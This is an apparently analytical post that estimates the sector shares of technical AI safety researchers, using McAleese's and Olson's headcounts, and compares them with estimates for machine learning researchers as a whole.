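Universities very likely added more than three safety researchers in new groups. Safety papers at the large machine learning conferences multiplied in those years, and most of them had no known connection to the field's organisations. Many of their authors must work at universities, where a search for safety organisations would usually miss them.

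McAleese found more university groups in 2025 than in 2022. The groups new to his list have 79 FTEs, but 76 of those are in groups that, by his dates, already existed in 2022. The university share for 2022 was therefore probably too low, and the 2025 share may be too low for the same reason.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row of the next table changes one thing about the 2025 count, except the last, which combines two changes.

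| Version of the count | Total | Frontier developers | Other companies | Universities | Nonprofits and independents | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's 2025 table | 604 | 15% | 12% | 23% | 42% | 8% |
| Without training and support bodies | 521 | 17% | 14% | 26% | 33% | 10% |
| With 80 more independents | 684 | 13% | 11% | 20% | 49% | 7% |
| With 60 more government staff | 664 | 14% | 11% | 20% | 38% | 17% |
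| With Olson's company count | 892 | 42% | 8% | 15% | 28% | 6% |
| With 620 more academics | 1,224 | 7% | 6% | 62% | 21% | 4% |
| With Olson's count and 620 more academics | 1,512 | 25% | 5% | 50% | 17% | 3% |

The training and support bodies are MATS, Constellation, Apart Research, the London Initiative for AI Safety and PIBBSS, which runs research fellowships. Some of their 83 FTEs may also be counted under other organisations. Removing all 83 overcorrects for any double counting, because people on these programmes do research and not all of them have another employer on the list. Nonprofits still have the largest share after the removal, at 33%.

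Adding 80 independents brings back the "other" row at its 2022 size. The true number of independents is probably well above the two in the 2025 table, but some of the original 80 were students or trainees, so 49% is probably too high a share for nonprofits and independents combined.

The frontier developers' share depends most on which company count is used. McAleese counts 85 FTEs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while Mentat reports 373 from Olson's column, which also covers xAI. Using the higher figure makes frontier developers the largest sector, at 42%, and brings the share for companies of all kinds to 51%.

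This version probably overstates the companies' share. Olson counted about six months after McAleese did. If the rest of the field grew at 26% a year in between, the frontier developers' share would be 40% instead of 42%. A bigger problem is that her 373 may include policy and trust-and-safety jobs, while McAleese tried to count only technical researchers at the nonprofits. If OpenAI had 125 safety staff (about the maximum under Arb Research's limit) instead of 200, the frontier developers' share would be 37% and the share for all companies would be 46%.

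With Olson's count, the other sectors have 756 people. For universities to make up half the field, they would also need 756, which is 620 more than McAleese found. Those 620 extra academics would be only 0.6 to 0.7% of Leech's estimate of the number of academics working on AI.

There is some evidence that the missing academics exist. Even at one paper each, the conference papers without a known connection to the field imply about 800 researchers, though not all of them are academics or work on safety full time. In *Expert Survey*, about half of the respondents had academic positions and over a quarter did research in industry, which is also close to the 50% and 30% in the last row of the table. However, the survey was small and found respondents through their papers, which favours academics.

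Companies make up a smaller share of the totals that include non-technical staff. In McAleese's non-technical table, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have 10 FTEs each out of 489, and no other frontier developer appears. Frontier developers therefore account for about 10% of his wider total of 1,100, compared with 15% of the technical total.

### A baseline for machine learning

A headcount of machine learning researchers provides a comparison for the safety headcounts. The paper counts and doctorate figures suggested that companies employ between a fifth and a half of machine learning researchers worldwide. A more direct figure for the United States comes from a study that linked publication records to the Census Bureau's data on employers and employees. The study, summarised in the Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention (and Money) Is All You Need*, followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades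 and found that 68% of them worked in industry by 2019, up from 48% in 2001.

The American figure is well above the worldwide range, but the two can both be right. Companies produced about 25% of American AI papers in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. If they employed 68% of the researchers, the ratio of papers per company researcher to papers per researcher elsewhere would be

(25 ÷ 68) ÷ (75 ÷ 32) ≈ 0.16

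Company researchers would then publish about a sixth as often as everyone else. If that were true worldwide, companies, which produce 11.5% of AI papers, would employ about 45% of researchers. This figure is rough, because it combines 2019 employment with 2024 papers and applies an American ratio to other countries. Dividing the remaining 55% among the other sectors in proportion to their papers gives an estimate for each.

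| Sector | Safety researchers, McAleese's table | Safety researchers, range across the versions above | All AI papers, 2024 | Machine learning researchers, rough estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | 27% | 13 to 51% | 11.5% | 45% |
| Universities | 23% | 15 to 62% | 68% | 42% |
| Nonprofits and independents | 42% | 17 to 49% | 4.6% | 3% |
| Government | 8% | 3 to 17% | 12.4% | 8% |

The last column is the right comparison for the two safety columns, because all three describe people. If the safety headcount were compared with the column for papers, companies would look heavily over-represented in safety (27% against 11.5%), when they may well be under-represented.

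### The nonprofit share

Nonprofits' share of technical AI safety researchers is at least 17% in every estimate, more than five times their estimated 3% share of machine learning researchers. For every other sector, the estimates of its share of safety researchers range from below its estimated share of machine learning researchers to above it.

The worldwide figure of 3% may be too low for comparison, since many safety nonprofits are in the United States and Britain. Based on Stanford HAI's figures, nonprofits produced about 12 or 13% of American AI papers in 2024, compared with 2% of China's. If American nonprofits publish as many papers per researcher as universities do, and companies employ 68% of researchers, then nonprofits employ about 5% of AI researchers in the United States.

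Nonprofits would have only 5% of technical safety researchers if the field had about 5,000 researchers and none of the additional people worked at nonprofits. That total is well above McAleese's 604, and more than the roughly 3,800 reached by adding the highest estimate based on conference papers.

The result could fail under harsher assumptions. Using Olson's company count, adding 620 academics and excluding training and support bodies would reduce nonprofits' share of the field to 12%, no more than their share of American AI papers. But this compares people with papers and excludes organisations that many safety researchers work for, so a large nonprofit share is still the best-supported difference between safety and machine learning as a whole.

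Funding and pay help explain the difference. Early safety research had little commercial value, and donors who cared about existential risk paid for it directly. Most machine learning research didn't need such donors because companies and governments were willing to fund it. Universities and nonprofits would also struggle to match company pay for the most sought-after people. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (2026), the paper that the Institute summarises, found that earnings at or above the top 1% threshold rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry between 2001 and 2021, after inflation, and from $301,000 to $392,000 at universities.

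### Whether companies have a smaller share of safety

McAleese's 27% is well below the 45% estimated for machine learning, but a fairly small undercount could close the gap. If he missed only company staff, about 198 more of them would bring companies to 45%. If he also missed people elsewhere, companies would need more:

missing company staff = 198 + 0.82 × missing researchers in other sectors

Olson's figure adds 288 company staff to McAleese's count, which would put companies above 45% if the rest of his table is complete. But if McAleese missed 110 or more researchers outside companies, those 288 would not be enough. He could easily have missed that many at universities alone. If he missed 620 academics, companies would need about 700 more safety researchers than he counted to reach 45%.

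The best argument that safety research is less concentrated in companies starts with these missing academics. Nearly all the university researchers in McAleese's table belong to groups with a recognisable safety label, and the conference papers suggest that hundreds of others work on safety too. Adding them lowers the company share, whichever company count is used. The American comparison also supports a lower share. Without Google DeepMind, the UK institute and the other groups mainly outside the United States, companies have about 26% of the remaining FTEs, far below 68%. Even Olson's count, which probably includes people who aren't researchers, puts companies at only 51%.

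However, the American gap may partly come from how the study classified employers. If its 68% is a share of people in industry and academia alone, the matching figure from McAleese's worldwide table is 163 company researchers out of 299, or 55%. If "industry" includes nonprofits, the matching figure is 417 out of 604, or 69%, and the gap disappears. The study also started from publication records, so it may include people who once wrote AI papers and now have company jobs with little research in them. McAleese would not have counted people who once wrote safety papers and now have jobs like that.

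The opposing argument is that companies look under-represented only because outsiders can't see their staff. The companies' share would just reach 45% with 205 more people, which means raising Google DeepMind from 30 to 40, in line with a reader's comment on the 2025 post, OpenAI from 15 to 125 and Anthropic from 40 to 125. But the figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are the highest that Arb Research's limits allow, and the calculation assumes that the university count is complete.

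Publication records give the opposing argument more support. In Strauss and colleagues' comparison of five companies and six American universities, the companies had about 36% of the safety papers and 30% of all generative AI papers, with fractional counting for both. Both shares cover the same institutions, so differences in how often companies publish should largely cancel out. If company researchers worked on safety less than academics do, companies would have a smaller share of safety papers than of other papers, unless they were also more willing to publish safety work. But the five companies include the frontier developers with the best-known safety teams, and most of the thousands of other companies that do machine learning research have no reason to study advanced AI risk. The safety papers also include reliability research, much of which wouldn't count under a narrow definition.

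A broad definition could raise the company share much further. Adding Arb Research's 500 or more post-training staff to the version with Olson's count would give companies 68% of about 1,400 people, if the two groups didn't overlap. The match with the American figure for AI researchers is a coincidence and depends on using a broad definition for companies and a narrow one for everyone else. Under the broad definition behind the Georgetown data, universities would gain thousands of people who work on fairness, robustness and similar subjects.

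On a narrow definition, companies probably employ a smaller share of safety researchers than of machine learning researchers. Their share reaches 45% only if the numbers of safety researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI are near the top of the plausible range and McAleese missed few people elsewhere. On a broad definition, it is unclear whether the company share is larger or smaller than in machine learning, because nobody has counted company and university staff by the same rule.

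The university share is just as uncertain. McAleese's 23% is about half the estimate for machine learning, but universities would reach 42% of the field if he had missed about 200 academics and nobody else. With Olson's company count, he would need to have missed about 410 academics. Either number is a small fraction of the academics who work on AI. The government share of 8% happens to equal the estimate for machine learning, but one new institute the size of Britain's would raise the government share to 15%.
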